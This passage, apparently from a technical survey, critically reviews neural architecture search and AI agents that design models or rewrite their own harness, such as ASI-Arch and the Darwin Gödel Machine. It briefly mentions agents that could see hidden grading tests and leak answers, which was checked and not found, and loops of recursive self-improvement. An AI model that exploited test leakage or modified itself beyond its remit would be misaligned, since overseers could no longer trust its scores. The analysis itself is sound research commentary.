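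They searched for two kinds of cell, one that keeps the size of the image and one that shrinks it. Each cell consists of five combinations. A combination takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outcomes. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to fill in the two cells, although many describe the same network.

1. Train 100 random architectures and record their accuracy on held-out images.
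2. Draw 25 members of this population at random and make the most accurate one the parent.
3. Copy the parent with one random change, usually a different operation or a different input for one operation.
4. Train the child, record its accuracy and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member, however accurate it is.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the search has trained 20,000 architectures, then return the most accurate one on record.

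Step 5 protects the search from lucky scores, although it can discard good architectures. The same architecture scores a little differently each time it is trained. Under the usual rule, which removes the worst member of the sample, an architecture with a lucky score could keep producing children for the whole experiment. With regularised evolution, the best of 100 members appears in about 22% of the samples and is removed after 100 cycles, so it has about 22 children on average. Its design survives only if its descendants also do well when trained from scratch. In smaller experiments, Real and colleagues found that removing the oldest member usually worked better than removing the worst.

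One such search took 450 GPUs about seven days, even though Real and colleagues used a proxy evaluation, training small versions of the networks for only 25 passes through the data. They then enlarged the best designs and trained them for longer. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, correctly classified 82.8% of test images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best hand-designed network in their comparison reached 81.5%. NASNet-A, which reinforcement learning had found in the same search space, reached 82.7% at about the same size as AmoebaNet-A. Real and colleagues reached a record 83.9% only by making AmoebaNet-A about five times larger, so the record was due more to size than to evolution.

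They also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions. Evolution and reinforcement learning ended with similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster at the start, and its networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning.

### One set of weights for every candidate

Weight sharing made the search practical for most researchers, who don't have 450 GPUs. The program trains one large network, called a supernet, instead of training each candidate separately. The supernet contains every option at every position, and a candidate is one path through it. For each batch of training images, the program picks a path and updates only the weights along it. Afterwards, it can score any candidate by testing that candidate's path alone, with no further training. In the six-layer example, 36 blocks of weights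 would serve all 46,656 architectures.

*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea of sharing weights between candidates to ENAS, a 2018 method that shortened a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one. Li and Talwalkar estimate that a search takes four hours per candidate with full training, 19 minutes if weak candidates are stopped early, and less than a minute with shared weights.

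But each block in the example belongs to 7,776 different architectures, so its weights are a compromise between them. A candidate can do badly with these weights and still do very well when trained alone. To measure how much this affects the ranking, Yu and colleagues trained each of the 32 small text-prediction networks in a search space separately ten times, which gave them the true ranking. They compared it with the rankings from ten supernets using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average tau was −0.004.

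Image networks did better, but tau fell from 0.441 in the smallest space to 0.195 in the largest. At 0.195, the supernet puts about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings are also unstable. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that, in a space of 46,656 architectures, an extra tenth of a pass through the training data reversed the order of nearly a quarter of the pairs.

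Yu and colleagues then repeated two searches with true accuracies, taken from a published table of 423,624 architectures that other researchers had trained. With shared weights, the best result of ten ENAS searches had only a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random picks. With true accuracies, the chance was 90%. For a second method, NAO, the chance rose from 62% to 92%. The search methods could evidently find good architectures when the scores were reliable. According to *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), weight sharing still remained popular because it is so efficient.

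### How close random search came

Early papers compared their methods with very weak versions of random search. Li and Talwalkar note that the ENAS paper tried a single random architecture and that the paper on DARTS, another leading method, tried 24 on images. DARTS gives every option in the supernet an adjustable strength, so gradient descent can tune the architecture along with the weights.

Li and Talwalkar ran random search in the same space as DARTS, with about the same computing budget. One version tested more than 700 random architectures and repeatedly dropped the weaker three quarters. The other trained a supernet on random paths and used it to pick the best of several thousand random candidates. The table shows errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

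| Method | Test error (%) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B, evolved in a different space | 2.55 | 3,150 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 10 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 | 9.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 9 |
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 3.29 | 4 |

DARTS beat random search with shared weights by only 0.07 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. Random search did slightly worse over six repeats, averaging 2.92% error. On a text-prediction benchmark, it beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in another. Evolution has the lowest error in the table, but it used over 300 times as much computation and searched a different space, so the results are only roughly comparable.

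Yu and colleagues used an even weaker baseline, a single random architecture with no search. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, random architectures averaged 96.5% accuracy, DARTS 96.6%, ENAS 96.8% and NAO 96.9%. They conclude that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling, but ENAS and NAO did better on images in their own statistical tests, so the advantage there was probably real, though less than half a percentage point. On text, the random architectures beat both DARTS and NAO on average.

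In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they used the same procedure to train eight architectures found by the search and eight random ones from the same space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than the average random architecture, and its largest gain was 2.9%. Only one of the eight methods, NSGANet, was evolutionary, and it trained its candidates separately instead of sharing weights. Its average gain was the highest of the eight, but still just under 1%.

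Their other experiments show that accuracy depended more on how people had arranged the cells than on which operations the search put in them. They trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and all of them scored between 96.2% and 97.6%. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed changed its score by up to 0.4 points, so a search could gain little over random choice. When they replaced the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points.

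The training recipe mattered even more. Yang and colleagues trained random architectures with standard improvements, such as hiding patches of the training images, training for longer and widening the layers. Accuracy rose by more than 3 percentage points, and the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

Bender and colleagues suspected that these spaces were too small and too carefully prepared for search to do much better than random choice. They used reinforcement learning and shared weights to search larger spaces for ImageNet classifiers that had to run within a fixed time. One search took about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random architectures. In a space of 10²¹ architectures, their method reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the best of 20 random architectures. In a space of 10⁴³, it reached 76.6%, compared with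 74.1% for the best of 20 random architectures and 74.9% for the best of 250.

The difference comes from how many poor designs each space contains. In Bender and colleagues' largest space, the accuracy of random architectures had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 0.23 in the DARTS space, although the datasets also differed. Search helps more when people have excluded fewer bad designs in advance. Even in the largest space, though, it only matched MobileNetV3, an existing design in that space, which scored 76.5%.

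These results are not strong evidence against evolution in particular, because most of the methods that struggled were not evolutionary. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) compared regularised evolution with a search guided by shared weights under equal time limits, and found evolution more reliable in most search spaces. Evolution that uses language models to make edits needs separate tests against repeated sampling, because those edits are far from random.

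### Language models in place of mutation

*CoLLM-NAS* (Li, Lin and Wang, 2025) keeps the search space and the supernet but replaces the evolutionary step with two language models. In the experiments, both are copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model.

1. The Navigator receives a target accuracy and a limit on the network's size or computation, and writes a search strategy in words.
2. The Generator turns the strategy into specific architectures. It has no memory of earlier rounds.
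3. An ordinary program discards invalid and repeated architectures and tests the others with the supernet's weights.
4. The Navigator, which remembers every round, reads the results and revises the strategy. The process returns to step 2 until it reaches the target or runs out of rounds.

Li and colleagues applied this to three existing systems whose developers had used evolutionary search. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for four of the eight networks they compared.

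| System | Evolution (%) | CoLLM-NAS (%) | Candidates allowed | GPU-days of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA, small | 77.2 | 77.6 | 5,000 → 250 | not comparable → 0.12 |
| SPOS | 73.6 | 73.8 | 1,000 → 250 | 0.32 → 0.09 |
| AutoFormer, tiny | 74.7 | 75.3 | 1,000 → 250 | 1.0 → 0.1 |
| AutoFormer, base | 82.1 | 82.3 | 1,000 → 250 | 1.0 → 0.1 |

The search used between a third and a tenth of the resources, including those needed to run the language models. These figures exclude training the supernet, which both approaches need, so the percentage saving on the whole process is smaller. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.6 points across the eight networks. Li and colleagues report the best of three runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The comparison with OFA also changes the evaluation method, because OFA used a program that predicts accuracy, while CoLLM-NAS tests its candidates directly.

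CoLLM-NAS was also tested on NAS-Bench-201, a table of small architectures with known accuracies. Each cell has six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. A search looks up accuracies in the table, so its results don't depend on a supernet. In ten runs of 100 lookups each on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, random search averaged 71.5%, evolution 72.7% and CoLLM-NAS 73.4%. The best architecture in the table has 73.5%. To make fair comparisons easier, *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) followed NAS-Bench-201 by bringing together 25 combinations of search space and dataset that allow such lookups.

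Part of CoLLM-NAS's lead may come from memory. NAS-Bench-201 had been public since 2020, so Qwen3 could have learned from papers that discuss the benchmark's best architectures. Li and colleagues argue that the model understands what makes an architecture good, because it ranked ten architectures almost correctly without seeing their scores (a Kendall's tau of 0.89 on CIFAR-10). But this test was easy. One of the ten had no working connection between input and output and scored 10%, the same as guessing. Another had the highest accuracy in the table. A random draw of ten would include that architecture only about once in 1,600 attempts, so the ten were probably not chosen at random. All 40 trials also appear to have used the same ten architectures.

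The language models in CoLLM-NAS choose only from options that people set in advance. In the OFA space, they choose the image resolution, the number of layers in each of five stages, and each layer's filter width (3, 5 or 7) and expansion ratio (one of three), which sets how wide the layer is inside. People also designed the blocks, trained the supernet, and set the target accuracy and the limit on computation. The space contains about 10¹⁹ architectures, but none with a type of layer that its designers left out. Agents that write architecture code freely can invent such layers, but a ready-made supernet has no weights for them, so each new design needs its own training.

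## Architecture search by language-model agents

An agent that writes architecture code can invent a new kind of layer, change how layers exchange information, or rewrite part of the training program, instead of choosing from a list of options. The search space therefore contains almost any program that trains a network, and many of the programs an agent writes don't work. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two search systems the same language model and 120 attempts each. OpenEvolve, a general tool for evolving programs, produced a valid result in 8.3% of its attempts. Their own system, ASI-Arch, which checks and repairs the code, did so in 37.4%.

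The agent also starts with knowledge of published human designs, and some systems give it more papers to consult. Its proposals are therefore likely to resemble something people have already built.

Because each new design needs its own training run, the systems below test designs in tiny models and scale up only the best. Their results are useful only if the designs that perform best in small models also perform best in large ones.

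### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, present two systems that give agents different amounts of freedom. In AIRA-Compose, the agents arrange layers of three known kinds. Attention layers let each token draw information from earlier tokens, MLP layers process each token separately, and Mamba layers process tokens in order while keeping a summary in a fixed-size memory. If each layer can be any of the three kinds, there are about 43 million possible 16-layer stacks.

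AIRA-Compose used 11 agents with a budget of 24 hours. The agents tested candidates with millions of parameters, and Pepe and colleagues scaled the best patterns up to models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures. The "AIRAformers" are Transformers, built from attention and MLP layers, and the "AIRAhybrids" add Mamba layers.

At 1 billion parameters, the new architectures consistently beat Llama 3.2, a Transformer from Meta. The best two, AIRAformer-D and AIRAhybrid-D, improved accuracy on downstream tasks by 2.4% and 3.8%. Much of this gain may be possible without agents, though. In *Composer*, Acun and colleagues (2026) used a conventional search that also tests small models and enlarges the best ones, and they report average accuracy gains of up to about 2% over Llama 3.2 and earlier baselines. However, the AIRA designs beat Composer's at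 1 billion parameters, which is the more relevant comparison for judging the agents.

A simple hand-designed layer order is another useful comparison for hybrids. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) reports that, in models with 24 layers and 130 million parameters, no tested order was significantly better than spreading the attention and MLP layers evenly.

Pepe and colleagues also report that AIRAformer-C scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best Transformer. AIRAhybrid-C scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a hybrid from Nvidia, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid. An architecture that improves faster with scale isn't necessarily better at a given size. By the first two figures, Composer's best Transformer scales about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2, yet Acun and colleagues found lower loss for their designs from 350 million to 8 billion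 parameters. If both results hold for that Transformer, its advantage must shrink as models grow.

In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote code for new attention mechanisms and for training scripts. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark with long inputs, the agents' best attention mechanisms came within 2.3% of the best human result on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text.

The training scripts ran on Autoresearch, a benchmark by Andrej Karpathy. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent receives a single-file program that trains a Transformer with about 50 million parameters, and must reduce the final validation loss within a fixed training time. It may change the model's shape, the attention pattern, the optimiser settings, the learning-rate schedule and the batch size, but not the data or the evaluator. The score is in bits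 per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

The best AIRA-Design agent reached 0.968, beating the lowest published score. Since the agent could tune the whole recipe, the score doesn't show that it found a better architecture. The result isn't a success for evolution either, because the agent, which Pepe and colleagues call "Greedy Opus 4.5", combined Claude Opus 4.5 with greedy search. Greedy search keeps developing the best solution so far instead of drawing parents from a population.

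### How ASI-Arch designs a layer

ASI-Arch searches for better versions of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier token, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention replaces the earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The starting design was DeltaNet, published in 2024. For each token, DeltaNet calculates a key k, which determines where to write in the memory S, and a value v, which is what to store there. It then updates the memory:

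new S = S + β × (v − Sk) × kᵀ

Sk is what the memory currently returns for this key, and β sets how much of the difference between Sk and the new value to correct. If the memory returns 4, the new value is 10, β is 0.5 and the key has length 1, the memory will return 7 after the update. This correction lets DeltaNet replace outdated information instead of adding new values to it.

ASI-Arch changes this layer in the following loop.

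1. Draw a parent from the ten best designs so far and four further examples from those ranked 11 to 50.
2. Retrieve three notes from a "cognition base", which holds about 150 notes on roughly 100 papers about linear attention. The program chooses notes that address weaknesses found in earlier experiments.
3. Have a language model write a new layer and explain the reason for it. Reject the proposal if it is too similar to an earlier one or breaks a technical rule.
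4. Train a model with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and repairs it.
5. Have another model compare the result with those of the parent and its other children, and store the analysis for later rounds.

Related designs often differ in only a few parts, so comparing them in step 5 can suggest which part caused a difference in results. Step 4 also stops training runs whose loss is suspiciously low, because a coding mistake that lets a model see the token it is supposed to predict would otherwise look like a major improvement.

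The fitness function has three equal parts:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

The function σ compresses large improvements so that neither measure dominates. The judge is a language model that rates complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and its successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10. The score is rescaled to between 0 and 1. Because σ flattens as improvements grow, the judge's score counts for more in the later stages.

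### What 1,773 experiments produced

Xu and colleagues ran 1,773 experiments at 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. They enlarged about 150 of the designs to 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. Finally, they trained five designs with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for the first stage. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

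| Model | Tests used in the search (%) | New tests (%) | All 14 tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
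| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, beats Mamba2 by 0.63 points. The main claim is based on their gains over DeltaNet, 0.97 points against 0.34, and the ratio of nearly three makes the difference sound larger than it is. FusionGatedFIRNet was also chosen after the test as the best of five finalists. The five average 51.60%, 0.22 points above Mamba2, and one scores below it. The perplexities are more convincing because all five finalists have lower perplexity than the three human designs, although HierGateNet's lead is only 0.01.

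The gains were also smaller on tests that the search had never used. On average, the five designs beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the tests used in the search and by 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues take the 0.29-point gain as evidence against overfitting. Some of the improvement does carry over to new tests, but more than half of it may not.

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, which favours the new designs because they are slower. Xu and colleagues found that the five finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could therefore have trained on roughly 20% to 50% more text in the same time on the same hardware. Better low-level code might close some of this gap.

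The winning designs are new combinations of familiar parts. Most combine DeltaNet's memory for distant text with short filters for nearby text, and use gates to control how much each contributes. Many gates divide a fixed total between the two, so giving 70% to the filters leaves 30% for the memory. FusionGatedFIRNet sets each gate independently, so both gates can be nearly fully open at once.

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each idea in all the designs. It attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the cognition base, 38.2% to analyses of earlier experiments and 10.1% to originality. Among the 105 best designs, the share from analyses of earlier experiments rose to 44.8% and the share from originality fell to 6.6%. The labels are only as reliable as the model that assigned them, and an idea labelled original may come from a paper that the model that proposed it saw in training.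 Still, the shares suggest that the search succeeded mainly by combining and refining published ideas.

The findings also transferred to some extent. Xu and colleagues had the system turn its best designs into general rules and apply them to three other architectures at 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, whose structure is similar to DeltaNet's, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2.

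The paper emphasises that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. But the bar for counting a design stayed fixed, so once all the parents were better than DeltaNet, the search could keep producing children that were also better than DeltaNet without making further progress. About 78% of the top designs found after the first 900 experiments had parents from those 900, so the later search mostly made new variations on early successes.

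In a revised version of the paper, Xu and colleagues repeated the search twice with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 120 results each time. The best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, so the early part of the search seems repeatable. However, the developers did these reruns themselves, and both were much shorter than the original search. A third run replaced the hand-made cognition base with one compiled by GPT-5.5 and reached 2.55. That is only 0.03 above the better rerun, a smaller gap than the one between the two reruns, so the AI-compiled base worked about as well.

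The comparison between ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve is less informative than it looks. ASI-Arch's best candidate reduced the training loss by 6.4% compared with DeltaNet, while OpenEvolve's reduced it by 0.9%. But ASI-Arch had about 45 valid designs to choose from and OpenEvolve had about ten, so much of the difference may come from the code checks and repairs.

### ASI-Evolve

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) turns the same loop into a general system for AI research. It keeps the cognition base and the analysis step, and lets the user choose how to select parents, for example greedily or with MAP-Elites. Its architecture results come from the same 1,773 experiments as those in the ASI-Arch paper, and the table of scores is identical, so they are not a second success. For the final training runs, however, *ASI-Evolve* reports 100 billion tokens, while the ASI-Arch paper reports 15 billion.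 The smaller figure fits the 30,000 training steps and the batch size given in the ASI-Arch paper, while the larger one may come from the dataset's name, "sample-100BT".

The new experiments concern training data and reinforcement learning. ASI-Evolve wrote cleaning rules for different kinds of academic web text, and Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Average accuracy over 18 benchmarks was 44.1% with the cleaned text and 40.2% with the original. Almost 90% of this gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on the original text had scored close to random guessing. On one of them, MMLU, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. The model may have learned more facts from the cleaned text, but it may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

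For reinforcement learning, the system searched for improvements to GRPO, the method that GEPA was compared with. One of its algorithms compares each answer with every other answer in the group, rather than with the group's average, and limits how much any single comparison can count. The best results on mathematics competitions were 12.5 points above GRPO on one set and 11.7 on another. These sets are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 11.7 points is equivalent to 3.5 problems.

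Xu and colleagues used a geometry puzzle, packing 26 circles into a square, to test the value of the cognition base and the analysis step. Candidate packings are quick to check and the feedback is clear, so the results may not apply to architecture search, where each test takes hours and the scores are noisy.

### Having the model design the search space

Agents can also be combined with conventional search, as in AgentNAS, a system described in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026). A language model first writes a complete architecture for the task. It then turns the architecture into a scaffold with named slots and writes several interchangeable modules for each slot. A conventional search algorithm chooses among the modules.

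Suppose the scaffold has four slots, for reading the input, mixing nearby information, mixing distant information and producing the output. With five modules per slot, the model has to write 20 modules, and the search can combine them in 5⁴ = 625 ways. The modules must fit together in every combination, so they are harder to write than a single working network. Jeong and colleagues tested five language models and found that all of them could design a good starting architecture, but building a usable search space required a more capable model.

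Unlike CoLLM-NAS, AgentNAS therefore doesn't need people to write the options. But once it has fixed the slots, the search can't add a module that the model left out. ASI-Arch can introduce new modules throughout the search, but it produces many more failed programs.

These searches also vary greatly in how much compute they use. ASI-Arch used 20,000 GPU-hours, whereas *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (2026) presents a search designed to run on a single consumer graphics card, in which the model keeps feedback from earlier attempts.

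### Whether small models predict large ones

Xu and colleagues list results for ASI-Arch's 105 best designs, including scores at both 20 million and 340 million parameters for 100 of them. Calculated from these scores, the correlation between the two sizes is about 0.5 for training loss and about zero for benchmark accuracy. The most accurate design at 20 million parameters was slightly below average at 340 million, and the most accurate at 340 million had been below average at 20 million.

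The benchmark scores of the tiny models probably contain little information. Random guessing would average about 37% on the seven tests, and DeltaNet scored 36.2% at this size. The program also used only 500 questions per test, so luck could shift an average by about 0.8 points, nearly as much as the designs differed. The benchmark scores were one of the three parts of the fitness function, and that part may therefore have rewarded mostly chance. Training loss is more useful because every token contributes to it.

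The correlations would probably be higher across all 1,773 designs, since the list contains only those that passed both stages. Small tests seem better at separating good designs from bad ones than at ranking the good ones. Of the roughly 150 designs that Xu and colleagues enlarged, about 70% still counted as state of the art at 340 million parameters.

Four of the models can be followed to 1.3 billion parameters on the same seven tests.

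| Model | 20 million parameters | 340 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 36.2 | 41.2 | 57.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 36.6 | 42.1 | 56.3 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 37.0 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 39.4 | 44.0 | 58.7 |

FusionGatedFIRNet stayed ahead at every size, but its lead over DeltaNet fell from 3.1 points to 2.9 and then to 1.4. The largest models also trained on 15 times more text, so either the size or the extra training could explain the decline. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet at the two smaller sizes but scored lower at the largest, entirely because of one test of yes-or-no questions.

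Other searches also lost some of their gains at larger sizes. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Xu and colleagues found ten algorithms that beat GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model, but only three gave significant improvements in every subject with a 14-billion-parameter model. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent improve an image model through about 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time. The resulting model was strong on small benchmarks but below the state of the art on ImageNet. The agent also rediscovered several well-known results and got stuck for dozens of experiments. It recovered once it could make more kinds of changes, with the same underlying language model.

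One response is to run fewer but larger tests. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 AI agents, all using GPT-6 Astra. The search runs for only 80 iterations but tests models of about 150 million parameters, over seven times the size that ASI-Arch used. After each agent has had one turn, the program favours agents with good records but gives a bonus to those it has rarely picked. The best design is then enlarged to 1.3 billion parameters. The baseline is GDN2, a human design from 2026 that is harder to beat than the 2024 designs used as baselines for ASI-Arch.

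Use in a frontier model would be much stronger evidence, because a developer would be risking an expensive training run on the design. Leading developers rarely publish their models' architectures, so outsiders might not learn of such use. The published tests involve far smaller models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters for ASI-Arch and 3 billion for AIRA-Compose. FusionGatedFIRNet's lead halved between 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and these tests can't show whether any of it would remain at frontier scale.

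## Evolving the code of agents and of AI training

The agents in the previous section wrote code for new models, but their own code stayed the same. An agent's harness (the prompts, tools and code around its language model) is also a program, so an agent that can fix bugs in other people's software can also edit its own harness, without changing the model's weights.

Researchers make three claims about such systems. The weakest is that the search produces a better agent, which a higher score on new tasks would show. A stronger claim is that it produces a better improver, an agent that makes better changes than its ancestor would have made from the same starting point. The strongest is that the loop speeds itself up, so that each gain takes less time or money than the one before. A rising benchmark score supports only the first claim, because an improver that never changes can also raise the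 score.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on coding tasks and keeps an archive of agents from which to choose parents for new agents.

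The first agent in the archive is deliberately simple. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that can only show or overwrite a whole file. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, the search runs as follows.

1. Draw a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Show a second model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. Have o1 propose one general improvement and write it up as a feature request.
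3. Have the parent carry out this request on a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, test it on another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat from step 1 until the search has made 80 new agents.

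The agents can rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language models, the instructions to o1, or the rules for sampling parents and keeping children. In step 2, o1 also sees the hidden tests that decide whether a task counts as solved, so it could in principle pass on answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### Why weak agents stay in the archive

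An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Suppose the archive holds three agents.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 × 1/5 = 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 × 1 = 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 × 1 = 0.047 | 11% |

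A has the best score, but the search has already built on it four times, so B is now the most likely parent. Even C, which solves less than half as many tasks as A, has about a one in nine chance of being chosen.

Weak agents are worth keeping because a change that lowers the score at first can make a later improvement possible. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent includes two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. GEPA's acceptance test, which discards any prompt that fails to beat its parent, would have ended that line. One or both of these drops may have been noise, since chance alone shifts a score on 60 tasks by about 6 points. Even then, the archive was useful because it kept good agents whose scores were low by chance.

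### Gains on the two benchmarks

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with Claude editing the harness and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that the selected agent was particularly suited to those 50 tasks. The 50% on SWE-bench was also measured on tasks used for selection, so it is probably somewhat too high.

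Many of the improvements were practical. The agents changed their file tool to show selected lines and replace single passages, so they no longer had to rewrite whole files. They also began attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. This takes more model calls per task, so part of the gain may come from using more computation rather than from better design.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The rise from 20% to 50% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because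 both agents used the same model and faced the same faulty tests.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the evolved harnesses with other models.

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | Starting harness (%) | Evolved harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
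| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The harness from the SWE-bench search clearly helped other models, and it raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as much as searching on Polyglot itself. The harness from the Polyglot search was much less general, adding only about one point for either Claude model and 4.5 points when Zhang and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the starting harness did slightly better on Polyglot than o3-mini with the evolved one, so changing the model raised the score as much as 80 iterations of evolution did.

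One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, most of it for testing. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, and testing each of these on 60 tasks cost roughly $350, or about $14,000 in total before the larger tests. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost $5.

### What self-modification added

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the search with one part changed at a time.

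| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Parent is always the best-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad change held back all later ones. Self-modification mattered less, since the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot when the starting agent wrote every change. Only the remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that the agents got better at making improvements.

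The evolved agents were also apparently less likely to break the code they were editing. In the full method, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

Neither result is conclusive. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeat runs on SWE-bench. Both versions made 80 agents, but the full method cost about $22,000 and the fixed-improver version about $10,000, mainly because more of the full method's agents worked well enough to go on to further tests. An equal budget would have allowed the fixed-improver version many more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) is one of the later studies that match budgets.

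An agent's own score is also a poor measure of how well it improves others, since a strong agent can have weak descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, therefore judges an agent by its clade, the branch of the family tree that grows from it. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it combines the scores of all the agent's descendants to estimate the agent's potential for self-improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task instead of between generations.

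### Hyperagents and the editable improver

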